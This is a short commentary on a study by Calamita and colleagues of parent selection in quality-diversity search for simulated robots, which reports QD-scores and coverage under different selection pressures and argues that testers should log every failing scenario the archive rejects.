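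Several traits of parents were linked to their offspring's entry into the archive and survival there in opposite ways. Parents with a short line of ancestors tended to have offspring that got in, while those with a long line tended to have offspring that were still there 1,000 rounds later. Favouring parents whose offspring seemed likely to last didn't improve the search. With room for 4,096 solutions, a moderate preference for high-scoring parents gave a QD-score of 4.04 million, compared with 4.02 million for random choice. A strong preference cut the score by 64%, because the search stopped exploring and its coverage fell from nearly 100% to 52%. Favouring parents with long or short lines of ancestors made no clear difference.

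Calamita and colleagues give failure discovery as their motivation, but they searched for good performance in a simulated flat arm and two walking robots, so it is unknown whether the result holds for failures. Failure scores often have large flat regions, like the arm's timeouts, where a parent's score carries even less information.

For a tester, the replacement of scenarios in the archive matters more than the choice of parents. A designer loses little when a better level replaces a good one, but a failure that is replaced is still a failure of the robot, and it may have been the only example of its cause. Logging every failing scenario, including those the archive rejects, takes little storage and lets the tester re-sort them later with different measures.
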